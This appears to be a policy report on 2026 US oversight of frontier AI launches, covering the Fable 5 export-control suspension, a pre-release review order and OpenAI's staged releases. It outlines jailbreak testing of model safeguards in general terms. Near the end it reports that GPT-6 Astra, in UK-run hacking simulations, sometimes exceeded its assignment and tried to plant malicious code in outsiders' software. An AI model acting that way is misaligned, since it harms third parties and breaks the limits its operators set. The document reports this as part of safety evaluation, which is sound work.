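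The calendar does not show how much delay the order causes, because Larkfield would be running its own tests for much of this time anyway. If it had always planned to give Heron to partners on 21 April, letting officials in on 22 March need not delay that release. Sacks made the same point after the signing, calling the shorter window a "game changer" that let companies comply without delaying new models, according to MLex's *White House advisor Sacks calls 30-day review period 'game changer'* (2026). This is plausible for a developer that plans its launches well ahead, but it depends on a quick answer from the NSA and quick agreement on terms. The unpublished framework that officials completed in August may set deadlines for both.

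### A threshold that developers cannot see

Under Biden's reporting rules, a developer could estimate before training whether a model would pass 10^26 operations. Larkfield cannot do that for Heron. Its engineers can run public hacking tests, but they do not know how the scores relate to the classified threshold. To find out whether Heron is covered, Larkfield has to ask, which reveals to an intelligence agency that it may have a powerful model. Foreign developers may be especially reluctant. Ropes & Gray expects their home governments could object to developers giving models to an American signals intelligence agency.

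A model's designation may also change. The agencies have to "develop and maintain" the benchmark, so they will probably revise it as models improve, and the order does not require them to announce a change. A model that was below the threshold in March could be above it in September, even if the model itself is unaltered. A small update could also move a model above the threshold, and the developer would not know that it had been close. Customers and investors know even less, since they cannot tell whether a late launch is related to the designation.

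The White House has not been entirely clear about how much developers will learn. Its fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to a benchmark "against which industry may assess their models", which suggests that companies could run the test themselves. Under the order, however, the agencies build and maintain the test and share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

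Secrecy also makes it hard to check that the NSA director treats similar models alike. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute, who largely welcomed the order, told O'Brien that so much discretion set a "dangerous precedent". He feared that the government could use it against companies it was in conflict with, such as Anthropic, then in a legal fight with the Pentagon over a contract. His concern was hypothetical because nobody had yet built the benchmark. A designation also imposes no duties by itself, so a developer that misjudges its status breaks no rule. The harm a secret threshold can do therefore depends on how much pressure companies are under to take part.

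### First reactions

The White House presented the order as a limited measure. "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models," it wrote on social media on the day of the signing, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. The administration was still taking this line on 29 September, when the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order, though OpenAI's Chris Lehane added that safety frameworks should develop through democratic institutions.

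Several supporters in Congress wanted the review to be compulsory. Republican Senator Josh Hawley approved of the order but said he would "go farther", and promoted his own bill for mandatory evaluations. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, also welcomed it but complained that the administration had belatedly rediscovered something it "hastily dismantled in its first year". Senator Elizabeth Warren was harsher, calling the voluntary review a "free pass" for AI companies, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster*.

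The experts whom Rosen and O'Brien quote supported the order but criticised its details. Theo Bearman wanted the designation to take account of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and of models' ability to speed up AI research. He also wanted qualified outsiders to help with testing because government evaluators might not keep up with the number of new models, though he noted that outside evaluators had already struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies gave them. Joe O'Brien pointed out that the 30-day window counts back from a planned release, so it sets no date for examining models that a company never intends to release, which may be its most capable. The Congressional Research Service noted that the order came with no new money, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target for attackers.

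A commentator at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raised the opposite objection at the signing, arguing that the supposedly voluntary programme was an involuntary licensing regime. The commentator's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published by the foundation on 26 June, declared this analysis correct, citing the withdrawal of Fable 5 and the limited release of GPT-5.6. Those events show that officials restricted access to models within weeks of the signing. They are weaker evidence about the order itself, because the action against Fable 5 rested on export controls and the deadline for the new framework was still five weeks away. Warren's complaint and this one can both be right, since some developers depend on federal contracts far more than others.

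### The national security memorandum

On 5 June, three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers the government's own use of AI for defence and intelligence. It directs agencies to make the most advanced frontier models broadly available to national security staff "without delay", and to buy them from several suppliers. The public memorandum also calls for a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues" within 90 days, by 3 September.

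The memorandum gives the government more control over the companies that supply it, but does not regulate the release of models to the public. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Where the law permits, they must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, and end any work those companies do as subcontractors. The head of an agency may grant an exception for up to a year and must report it to the White House within 30 days.

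Trump rescinded Biden's October 2024 national security memorandum in the same document. CAISI's testing agreements did not depend on that memorandum, and the first agreements predated it.

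## The export-control directive against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, sent as a letter, closed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to every customer on Friday 12 June 2026. Its legal basis was export law, not the order that President Trump had signed ten days earlier. Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

### From launch to warning, 9 to 11 June

Anthropic released the two models together on Tuesday 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they share the same underlying model but have different safeguards. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that appear to seek help with hacking. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests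 as well, so that a user who got slightly past the boundary would usually reach only harmless material.

A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, either to unlock one behaviour (a narrow jailbreak) or a wide range of them (a universal jailbreak). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch without finding a universal jailbreak. The company warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had notified the government of the launch date several times and that nobody had objected.

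Relations between the administration and Anthropic were already strained. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a *Washington Post* report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations for access to the earlier Mythos model, and that Anthropic later told officials it had added about 50 more. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Some news accounts named SK Telecom, which denied this, and a source close to Anthropic said the company quickly cut off a telecommunications firm when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 went on sale. If so, part of the government already wanted export controls before the jailbreak gave it a reason to impose them.

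Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that led it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. Then, on Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day. Jassy also said he was worried about the hacking skills of every frontier model, including those of other companies, according to Herrera and Nolan's sources. At least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

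### The request and the letter, 12 June

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened on Friday, and most of the people who described it spoke anonymously. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. A source at Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company got a call at 1 p.m. Eastern time giving it 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. The source added that the government had never before suggested that exporting Fable 5 was such a threat.

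Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, gave the government's version on X. He wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks had been criticising Anthropic for months, so his account is hardly neutral. But it matches the anonymous accounts on the central fact that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw a model already on sale and Anthropic did not do so in time.

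Anthropic's executives argued by phone that the jailbreak was simple, that other models could produce the same results and that it revealed no flaw in their safety systems. This seems to have made things worse. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the government would never have imposed the controls if the company had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing the jailbreak as isolated. An unnamed senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026).

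Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. "Until further notice", the company would need an individual licence before exporting either model or letting a foreign national use it anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg News account of the letter in News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said that night that the government had given it only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

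### Why an order about foreigners reached everyone

Lutnick did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans. However, US export law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national, even inside the United States, as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. Anthropic was already keeping its models from foreign adversaries, but to obey Lutnick it would also have had to know the nationality of every user in the United States.

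The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Checking passports would not have been enough, because the export regulations treat permanent residents of the United States like citizens. Business accounts were harder to check, since a developer may know which company holds an account but not who is using it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises customers as well as developers to consider whether they need their own controls on users' nationality. Some of Anthropic's foreign employees also needed the models for their work.

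Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that the government wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export controls knowing that Anthropic could comply only by shutting it down. There is good evidence that the government wanted a complete block. Officials had asked for a complete withdrawal before they sent the letter. Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), published on the night of the order, reports that an official said after the letter was sent that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within weeks. It is less certain whether Lutnick knew that Anthropic could not check nationality. Export law gave him no direct power over sales to Americans, but it let him act in an afternoon.

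### The negotiations and the return

By Sunday 14 June, senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for meetings at the White House. Sacks wrote that the problem was serious but "should be easily resolved". By Tuesday the talks had stalled. According to press accounts that Herrera and Nolan cite, officials wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts say no one knows how to build. On Thursday, Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal that included a joint framework for judging which future jailbreaks were dangerous.

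Lutnick made the first concession in a second letter on 26 June. He had found "appropriate safeguards" in place for some users and dropped the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) put the number of organisations at more than 100, including government agencies. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time" and to adjust the licence requirements if circumstances changed, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He left the restrictions on Fable 5 unchanged, so the model with stronger safeguards stayed off the market longer, presumably because Anthropic sold it to the public.

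Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

| Date | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Paying customers | Selected Glasswing partners |
| Night of 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | More than 100 approved US institutions became eligible |
| 1 July | Customers worldwide | A set of US organisations, with wider access still under discussion |

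Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier would also make Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice, and an older, weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead.

The company also promised to give officials expanded early access to future models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would investigate serious jailbreaks quickly and tell the government about them, share its reports on misuse before publishing them, and set aside staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these commitments the government demanded. Anthropic described its list as a mixture of existing work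 and new proposals, while Lutnick referred only to a commitment to work on "protocols and standards and releases". He offered little more in public, writing on X that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable 5's "alignment" with US interests, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune.

Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria: how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would score low on the first criterion if Anthropic's tests are right. The scale is voluntary, and the Commerce Department does not have to consult it before sending another letter.

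### The Export Control Reform Act and individual notices

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 directs the president to control exports of items under US jurisdiction and their later movement between foreign countries or between users in one foreign country. Its stated requirements include stopping unauthorised transfers of technology to foreign persons "in the United States or outside the United States", according to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. The Commerce Department keeps the list of controlled items and issues the licences.

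Most controls are public rules that apply to every exporter, but the Act also lets Commerce notify people "individually by specific notice", in what is known as an is-informed letter, that they need a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and does not publish them. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) notes that the chipmaker Nvidia received such letters as recently as 2025. A private letter makes sense for a particular shipment to a suspicious buyer, because a published proposal would give the buyer months to stock up.

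The letter to Anthropic was broader than these. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick gave. One is a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence agencies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

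The lawyers at Mayer Brown thought the second ground had some factual basis, given what Mythos-class models can reportedly do. But they objected that Lutnick had used a rule about particular countries to require a licence for every foreign person, which they called unprecedented. The fear that Russian military intelligence will use Fable 5 is a good reason to keep it from Russia, but a weaker reason to keep it from a hospital in Toronto, unless one assumes that anyone abroad might pass on access.

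The emerging-technology ground raises a procedural question. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether he had followed the interagency and public notice process that they said the Act requires before Commerce identifies such a technology. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) also asks what made the risk of military intelligence use unacceptable and who carried out the technical tests. Commerce could reply that "interim" controls are meant to come before a full process, though this would be more convincing for a short emergency than for an order lasting "until further notice".

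### Whether using a model online is an export

Customers used Fable 5 on Anthropic's servers and never received its weights. This makes export-control rules awkward to apply, because they were written for machinery, blueprints and software that change hands.

Before 2026, Commerce had said that such access was usually not an export. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it advised that using software remotely in the cloud falls outside the rules if the user receives no controlled technology or source code. Mayer Brown points out that all three opinions were still on the department's website after the directive. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have that power.

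Calling the model "technology" is also a problem because, in export law, the word means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, such as the design data for a jet engine. Lutnick did not identify any item that people needed Fable 5 to develop, produce or use. A January 2025 rule under President Biden covered the weights of some models but did not treat a model as a controlled item separate from its weights, and Trump's Commerce Department declined to enforce it.

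The strength of the government's position depends on who is using the model and what they receive. A foreign engineer at Anthropic who can copy the weights or read the design documents receives something that export law has long covered in other industries, provided that Commerce has validly controlled it. That isn't true of a customer in Paris who gets help with a tax form. If a foreign customer persuades the model to write a working attack on a bank's software, however, the answer might itself be controlled technology. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce may have been concerned only with such offensive answers. If so, the order was far broader than necessary, because it also blocked ordinary uses such as tax help.

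The export regulations also generally exclude published information and software, meaning material that anyone may obtain and pass on, although officials have long made exceptions for some encryption software. The Act separately exempts whatever the president may not regulate under the part of the International Emergency Economic Powers Act that protects publications, films and other informational materials. Anthropic could not easily use the exclusion for published material because, although it sold access to almost anyone, it kept the weights, source code and training methods to itself. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has a much better claim to the exclusion. Under the present rules, Commerce may therefore find it harder to restrict a model that nobody controls than one whose developer can monitor users and switch it off.

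Most of the lawyers who commented were doubtful about the directive. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". The Cato Institute quoted an earlier article by Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel, who argued that legislators designed export rules for "discrete transfers of static information between known parties". The export lawyer Loveless makes the best case for the government in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. On this reading, export controls have always covered intangible technology and software, and a fast, sweeping suspension is the cautious choice because officials can stop the transfer first and settle the technical merits later. That is a reasonable defence of acting quickly, since nobody can take back an attack method once a foreign intelligence service has it, but it does not explain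 why remote use became an export in June 2026 after Commerce had said otherwise for 17 years.

### What stays confidential, and who can appeal

The Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, requires Commerce to withhold certain information from the public, including licence applications, licences and information from enforcement. The D.C. Circuit's *WI Proj Nuc Arms v. COMM* (2003) describes a similar clause in the Export Administration Act of 1979, with an exception for disclosures that the secretary found to be in the national interest. The 2018 Act keeps that exception, so Lutnick could have published his reasons. Another provision requires Commerce to keep the public "appropriately apprised" of changes in its export policy.

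Anthropic announced the order within hours, and reporters obtained both letters, but the technical case for it stayed hidden. Anthropic said that the letter contained no specific details of the security concern, so the company was partly guessing at the reason for the order. The annex listing the approved users of Mythos 5 raises a different problem, because an organisation that Lutnick left out would have had trouble finding out why, or whether a competitor had been approved.

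The Administrative Procedure Act normally lets a company ask a court to set aside a federal agency's decision as arbitrary, and requires agencies to publish proposed rules for comment. The Export Control Reform Act exempts Commerce's export-control functions from almost all of that law, including its chapter on judicial review. One exception covers civil penalties, so a company would get a formal hearing if Commerce tried to fine it for disobeying. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal agency that studies government procedure, described licensing decisions under a similar exemption in the older export law as "final and unreviewable".

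Licence applicants have some protection. Commerce must handle applications quickly and explain a refusal, and Congress recorded its view that a decision should generally take no more than 30 days. These protections don't help a company that disputes whether it needs a licence. Lutnick's letter had no end date, and he eventually removed the requirement instead of granting a licence.

People can still sue on the ground that an official went beyond the statute or violated the Constitution. On Tuesday 23 June, a customer called Legion LegalTech asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the directive, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion had employees in Canada and said that Fable 5 was integral to building and running its product. It argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech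 sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). A week later the controls were gone, and Legion dropped the case, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, published by its law firm, Spencer Fane. The suit ended without a ruling on whether remote access counts as an export. Commerce can make the same claim again, and another order this short-lived may also end before a judge rules.

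### The security case

The government's argument starts from the fact that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Only the safeguards kept the public from abilities that Anthropic considered too dangerous to sell. A trick that produced minor results in June might have led to something worse in July, and Anthropic admitted that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually. An official told Axios that the administration did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because they did not surpass Mythos's level. Any model at that level or above would need to go through the administration, so that the government could make sure its own defences were ready.

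Anthropic replied that in its tests, three less capable models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found for Amazon. Every model it tried, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the report's one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read the report at Anthropic's invitation, told Axios that Amazon's researchers had asked the kind of questions that defenders normally ask. She thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the report's contents.

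These tests come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from the result, and from an expert it picked. Findings from the government's own testers at CAISI would be more persuasive. Anthropic says those testers examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong, but the public learned this from Anthropic, in a month when officials had reportedly told CAISI to pause its public reports.

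On this evidence, the jailbreak probably gave attackers nothing they could not already get elsewhere. That finding does not address the government's worry about the next jailbreak, but the same worry applied on 9 June, when officials let the launch go ahead, and would apply to any later model with the same capabilities. Anthropic argued that a general rule of withdrawing models over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases, because every safeguard now in use has similar weaknesses.

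### Licensing without published criteria

On 12 June, Anthropic refused a request and suffered for it within a few hours, which is strong evidence of de facto licensing. One person familiar with the events told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House" and called the result "a de-facto licensing regime". The Center for American Progress later described the export controls as an implicit threat against all future frontier models, though it said that another administration might have acted similarly and that the action may have been legitimate.

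R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* goes further and calls the directive the same mandatory preclearance that Trump's June order had disclaimed, applied with even less process. "Preclearance" is not quite the right term, because it means getting approval before a release, and Anthropic launched Fable 5 without needing any. Transformer's description of an arbitrary system that acts after release fits the facts better. Such a system may also be worse for business than preclearance, since a customer who has built a product on a model loses more than one who is still waiting for it.

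Anthropic's handling of Mythos 5 after 30 June is stronger evidence of licensing. The legal controls had ended, so Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply anyone. Yet it said the same day that it was still coordinating with the government about restoring access for its other partners in the United States and abroad.

A normal licensing system has published criteria, a named decision-maker and a deadline. The four House members asked Lutnick for all three, and whether he had tested other companies' models against the same standard. The Cato Institute thought that if such restrictions were legal and necessary, the administration should impose them on many other models with advanced hacking skills. The official's answer about the Mythos bar is coherent, but in June nobody outside the government could check where the bar was, and agencies had until August to build the classified benchmark.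 With no published standard, critics could also suspect that officials were punishing Anthropic for its separate legal fight with the Pentagon, a motive Sacks denied.

Mayer Brown suggested that Commerce could be more open by using an existing category for newly controlled technologies to publish the technical features that worried it. Developers would then know roughly which models were at risk of a directive. A published threshold might show adversaries which abilities the government considers most dangerous, but a description as general as "finds and exploits unknown flaws without human help" would add little to what Anthropic had already advertised.

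### Customers, allies and other developers

Most customers could fall back on Anthropic's older, weaker models, which kept working. Security teams complained loudest. On 14 June more than a hundred cybersecurity and technology executives, from companies including Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked Lutnick and the national cyber director to lift the ban. They wrote that it had "taken the best models away from defenders", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. Their point is serious, though some of them wanted the product for themselves. The shutdown did nothing to stop attackers who used other models, and for two weeks it left software owners without the strongest tool for finding flaws before attackers did. Legion, a smaller customer, said in its lawsuit that every day of the ban disrupted its product and operations, as Gizmodo's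 *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* reported.

Allied governments learned that a decision in Washington could cut off their access overnight. Before the G7 summit, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, cited the episode as a warning against relying too heavily on American technology, and European officials renewed their calls for "AI sovereignty", according to The State of AI's *US clears Anthropic to bring back Mythos 5*. At the summit in France on 17 June, Amodei urged leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter" over AI regulation. The partial return on 26 June did little to reassure the allies. France's cyber defenders still could not use Mythos 5, although a French citizen working for an approved American company could. European and other allied officials told Semafor they were frustrated at depending on US decisions, and many foreign users still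 did not know when they would regain access.

The immediate problem for other developers was legal uncertainty. If remote use of a model is an export, a company selling an AI tool that scans software for flaws might need a licence for each foreign customer, and perhaps for foreign engineers who maintain its systems. Commerce's directive bound only Anthropic, but the official who spoke of the Mythos bar had told all developers that a model of that strength would need to go through the administration. HSF Kramer observed that the controls made it hard to say how voluntary the new pre-release review was, since Anthropic had shown the government its model in advance and worked with officials to reduce the risks. OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6 began on 26 June, the day Lutnick let the first organisations back onto Mythos 5.

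## The staged releases of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

On 26 June 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies because the government had asked it to limit the release. No statute, executive order or export-control letter compelled the company to agree. OpenAI put the model on general sale 13 days later. In September it also staged the release of a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, but cited its own safety policy as the reason.

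### How the request came about

OpenAI was cooperating with the government well before the public learned of any request to restrict a launch. It had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had held meetings at the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). Dent's *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026) reported that same week that the company would comply with the voluntary review in Order 14409. The directive that closed Fable 5 came a week later, so fear of similar treatment cannot explain why OpenAI first showed its model to officials.

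The request to limit the launch became public on 25 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that it came from two White House offices, the national cyber director's and the science adviser's. Altman had told staff about it the day before. The Information reported that he said complying was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. He also spoke that day to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. A source told Axios that Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

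Quartz (2026) reported that Altman told employees in a memo that the government was approving access one customer at a time. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or to start with so few. The memo set no firm end date, though Altman hoped for a general release a couple of weeks later.

### What OpenAI and the White House said

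Altman announced the launch on social media as "bad news". The Center for American Progress quotes him explaining that a limited preview was replacing "the open access launch we were planning on". OpenAI's more diplomatic announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol*, said that the preview was for trusted partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", and that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default".

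OpenAI described the process as sharing partners' names with officials and receiving feedback, according to Roytburg and Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. That description could mean that OpenAI chose its own partners and officials only received a list, or that officials could strike out names and so decide who got the model. Altman's memo and the accounts of government approval suggest that officials could strike out names.

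In the announcement, OpenAI also said that it favored "a phased release" partly because benchmarks cannot capture every way that people might use a model. It might therefore have staged the launch to some degree even without the request. But OpenAI published this explanation after agreeing to the request, and Altman's remark about a planned open launch is better evidence of what the company would otherwise have done.

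The restriction covered all three versions of GPT-5.6: Sol, the strongest, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. A source told Axios that the government had intervened because of "Mythos-like" capability. That description is plausible for Sol, which matched Mythos Preview on a test of writing software exploits while producing about a third as much text. It is less convincing for Terra, since OpenAI compared its general performance to that of GPT-5.5, which was already on sale. Officials did not publicly explain why the restriction included the cheaper versions.

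CAISI ran further tests during the preview, while OpenAI's technical experts stayed in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a source confirmed on 7 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. A White House official rejected that description, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies". OpenAI put the model on general release on 9 July. According to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026), Altman said the company had made "many changes" after a "collaborative back and forth" with the administration, and called the government's technical capabilities "impressive".

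The White House was right about the law, since Order 14409 gives nobody the power to approve a release. But its statement is hard to reconcile with Lutnick's wish for approval, or with a memo about officials clearing individual customers. If officials granted no permission, a company left out of the preview also had no formal refusal to appeal.

CAISI did not publish its results, and the government did not officially explain what risk had worried it. OpenAI's announcement did not name the partners. The most frustrating omission is what Altman's "many changes" were. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether OpenAI repaired a serious weakness during those 13 days, in which case the delay may have protected a great many people, or made minor changes that gave customers little benefit for the wait.

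### Astra and OpenAI's own rules

The Preparedness Framework is OpenAI's policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. Under it, the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026), the model's safety report, rates all three versions High for cybersecurity, one level below Critical. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, Sol found bugs and some building blocks of an attack but did not build a complete attack by itself. The High rating required safeguards but did not require OpenAI to limit the launch to 20 customers.

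OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) classes a model as Critical if it can do either of two things. The first is to find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them without human intervention. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal.

On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company expanded its safety testing, slowed the model's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. The framework required the slowdown until the right safeguards were in place. By 1 September the company had rated Astra Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that this rating calls for stronger protection during development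 as well as before release.

To test this, OpenAI's security experts gave Astra source code and standard research tools but no hints. In 29 hours, it found unknown flaws in a widely used browser and built a working attack, though the experts later discovered that their copy of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra adapted the attack to the official version in another 12 hours. It also breached a hardened operating system in under 12 hours. Irregular, an outside security firm, found that Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The results therefore left the rating open to some argument, and OpenAI chose the more cautious one even though it somewhat disadvantaged the company.

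On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to organisations in Daybreak Access, its programme for vetted cyber defenders. Paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the phased rollout to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

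Astra's longer-lasting limits apply to particular functions. Ordinary customers can use the model for most purposes, but it usually refuses to write an exploit that would prove a security flaw is real. In OpenAI's tests, it completed 2.4 per cent of such requests under standard settings and 92 per cent with Daybreak Blue, a setting for approved defenders. The June restriction, by contrast, kept all three versions of GPT-5.6 from nearly everyone, whatever they wanted to use them for.

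OpenAI also kept part of its own process confidential. An internal Safety Advisory Group advised the company's leadership, which decided that the safeguards were good enough. Both relied on a report that OpenAI published only in summary. OpenAI said the full version contained details useful to attackers. But the summary describes the threats OpenAI considered, the tests it ran and many of the scores, which is far more than the public learned about the government's review of GPT-5.6.

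### Government testing in the safety documents

The introduction to the GPT-5.6 system card states that the US government asked for the limited preview. The Astra card mentions neither CAISI nor any request from the US government, but it describes at length tests by Britain's AI Security Institute. In simulated hacking exercises, Astra sometimes went beyond its assignment and attacked outsiders, for example by trying to slip malicious code into another organisation's software. It did this in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not say whether the internet was off limits, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI published these unflattering results at launch, along with the institute's warning that its time had been limited.

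The British example shows that a government can test a frontier model before release and let the developer publish a useful account of the findings. Some results may still be unsafe to publish, since a working attack on a real browser is more sensitive than a count of misbehaviour in a simulation.

The card does not mention American testing. Officials may have asked for nothing, perhaps because OpenAI's own limits already satisfied them. Or they may have reviewed Astra under confidential terms, which is more plausible because they had completed their unpublished framework in August.

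| | GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber rating | High | Critical |
| Stated reason for staging | A government request, with some uncertainty about the model's abilities | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
| First users | About 20 companies approved by officials | Organisations in Daybreak Access |
| Wider access | 13 days later | Promised within days |
| Government tests on record | CAISI, according to Axios' source | Britain's AI Security Institute, according to OpenAI |
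| Main items withheld | US test results, partner names, detailed reasons for the request | The full internal safeguards report |

### Other releases since July

OpenAI released two smaller models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, on 22 September. It rated both High and gave them the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. GPT-6 Sol was about as good at hacking as GPT-5.6 Sol, which officials had wanted to limit to a few customers in June, yet OpenAI mentions no government request in its safety report. Officials may have kept the same standard and still seen no need for a request, because GPT-5.6 Sol had been on general release for more than ten weeks and another model of similar strength gave attackers little they did not already have.

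Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released model updates in the week of GPT-5.6's general launch, and Anthropic, Google and Meta announced theirs in the week of Astra's. Axios mentioned these launches in its reports on OpenAI but described no government role in them, which is weak evidence that there was none. Google DeepMind and xAI had signed testing agreements with CAISI in May, and Anthropic had promised officials expanded early access when Fable 5 returned. A preview under such terms might never become public, so it is unclear whether GPT-5.6 was an unusual case or just more visible than others.

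### How voluntary the cooperation was

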